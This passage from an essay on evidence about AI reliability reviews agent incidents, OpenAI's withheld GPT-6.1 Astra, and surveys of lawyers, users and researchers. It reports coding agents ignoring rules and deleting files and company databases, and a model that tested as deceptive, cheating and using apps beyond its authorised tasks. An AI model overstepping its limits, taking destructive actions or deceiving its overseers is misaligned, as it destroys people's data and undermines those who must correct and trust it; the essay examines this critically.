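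The three incidents call for different improvements. The Replit agent needed to follow a rule it already had, the agent Baude used needed to recognise an unstated limit, and Claude Code needed to check where a folder led before deleting anything. A more capable model might be better at all three, but these reports can't show whether newer agents make such mistakes less often, because nobody has published how often agents edit people's files safely. People also give better agents more access and harder work, so the number of serious incidents could rise even if each action became safer.

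These agents are hard for people to supervise because they act so quickly. Claude Code deleted an average of more than 450 files a second. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes another agent, in the coding tool Cursor, that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching the screen would have little chance of stopping either. Requiring approval before each deletion would be more useful, as would keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

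Replit responded with similar protections. Its chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. These measures limit the damage even if the model ignores an instruction, so they make the whole system more dependable without making the model more capable.

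### A capable model that OpenAI did not release

Incident records include only models that people could use, but companies sometimes find problems before release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) confirms that OpenAI made the decision for safety reasons.

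Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. The case is a clear example of greater capability without matching dependability. A model that can complete long tasks alone is valuable only if it stays within its instructions, because nobody is watching each step. An agent that is better at finding ways around obstacles may also be better at getting around restrictions.

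The public accounts do not include the test results or the standard that the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra or whether an earlier model would have passed the same tests. OpenAI continued to release more capable models despite the divergence. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *AI #195*, reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month.

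Companies' decisions about which models to release also affect how we should interpret records of use. If companies withhold their least dependable models, the released ones will look more dependable than capability alone would have made them. A good record would then be partly due to the company's testing and its willingness to delay a product.

### Records in the models' favour

Successes rarely make the news. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a sound brief has no reason to report it, and the court may never learn that a chatbot was used. Any collection of incidents will therefore make models look worse than they are unless someone also counts the successes.

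Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Liu and colleagues mention that 633,000 civil cases were pending in American federal courts in 2025. Charlotin's database has 524 American entries for that year, including some from state courts, which is fewer than one for every 1,200 of those federal cases. These figures don't measure how often language models fail. Calculating that would require the number of documents people wrote with AI, which nobody knows, and the number of errors that courts missed.

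Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the later trial in Penda's Kenyan clinics and found 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. This trial has a better denominator, but the review covered only warnings the model gave, so it can't measure how often the model failed to warn about a dangerous mistake.

AI can also catch human errors. When Liu and colleagues ran their checking agent on briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used language models, it found more than ten mistakes in the citations. In one, a lawyer had written 216 instead of 276 as the volume number.

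A hospital or law firm could produce a more informative record by logging every use of a model and asking experts to review a random sample, including uses that drew no complaint. If the experts reviewed 300 uses and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of serious errors was below 1%. They would need enough information about each use to recognise a mistake.

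### What users say about reliability

Surveys can reach people whose experiences never appear in a court record or a news report. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users, with a version of Claude as the interviewer. It asked open questions about what they hoped AI would do for them and what worried them about it. Unreliability was the most common concern, mentioned by about 27% of participants, ahead of worries about jobs.

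The questions were open, so people raised unreliability themselves instead of choosing it from a list, which is good evidence that it matters to many regular users. The other 73% might also have said models were unreliable if asked directly. The 27% figure doesn't measure how often answers were wrong, because one memorable mistake can be enough to make someone worry.

The sample is also biased, because people who gave up on AI over its repeated mistakes are unlikely to be among Claude's users. This could make the concern look less common than it is. But people who use a model every day have more opportunities to notice its errors. They can report only the errors they recognise, so a confident but false answer that nobody checked would not worry them.

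Repeating the survey could show whether the concern becomes less common as models improve, but it would not measure reliability directly, because users' expectations also rise. Someone who used a chatbot to write birthday messages in 2023 and now uses an agent to manage company accounts may worry more about errors, even if the newer system makes far fewer.

### What researchers believe

Experts disagree as much as the philosophers do about whether language models can understand language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people who worked on natural language processing, the field that produced language models. In the survey, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

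The statement concerned what some model could do in principle, not what any existing model did, and it left respondents to decide what counted as understanding. A researcher who took understanding to mean conscious grasp and one who took it to mean an internal model of the subject could have given opposite answers while agreeing on all the facts. When the statement covered models that also learn from images or other material, 67% agreed, which suggests that some respondents thought a connection to the world mattered.

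In the same survey, only 17% of respondents thought that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically every important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would think so, which means they overestimated the support for scaling. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what researchers think of the models of late 2026.

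The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about future progress in a survey for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It received 475 responses, mostly from academics. About 60% doubted that researchers would soon solve the problem of factual errors, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks.

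The question about factual errors bears more closely on high-stakes decisions than the one about general intelligence. A model could be dependable at checking prescriptions without having general intelligence, and very broad abilities might not stop a model from guessing when it should abstain. Someone could therefore believe that scaling won't lead to general intelligence but still expect it to make models reliable enough for particular jobs.

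Both surveys were voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Many respondents also had professional reasons to favour or doubt particular methods. More importantly, the experts were making forecasts, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Measurements of newer models are better evidence about factual errors than opinions collected in 2025.
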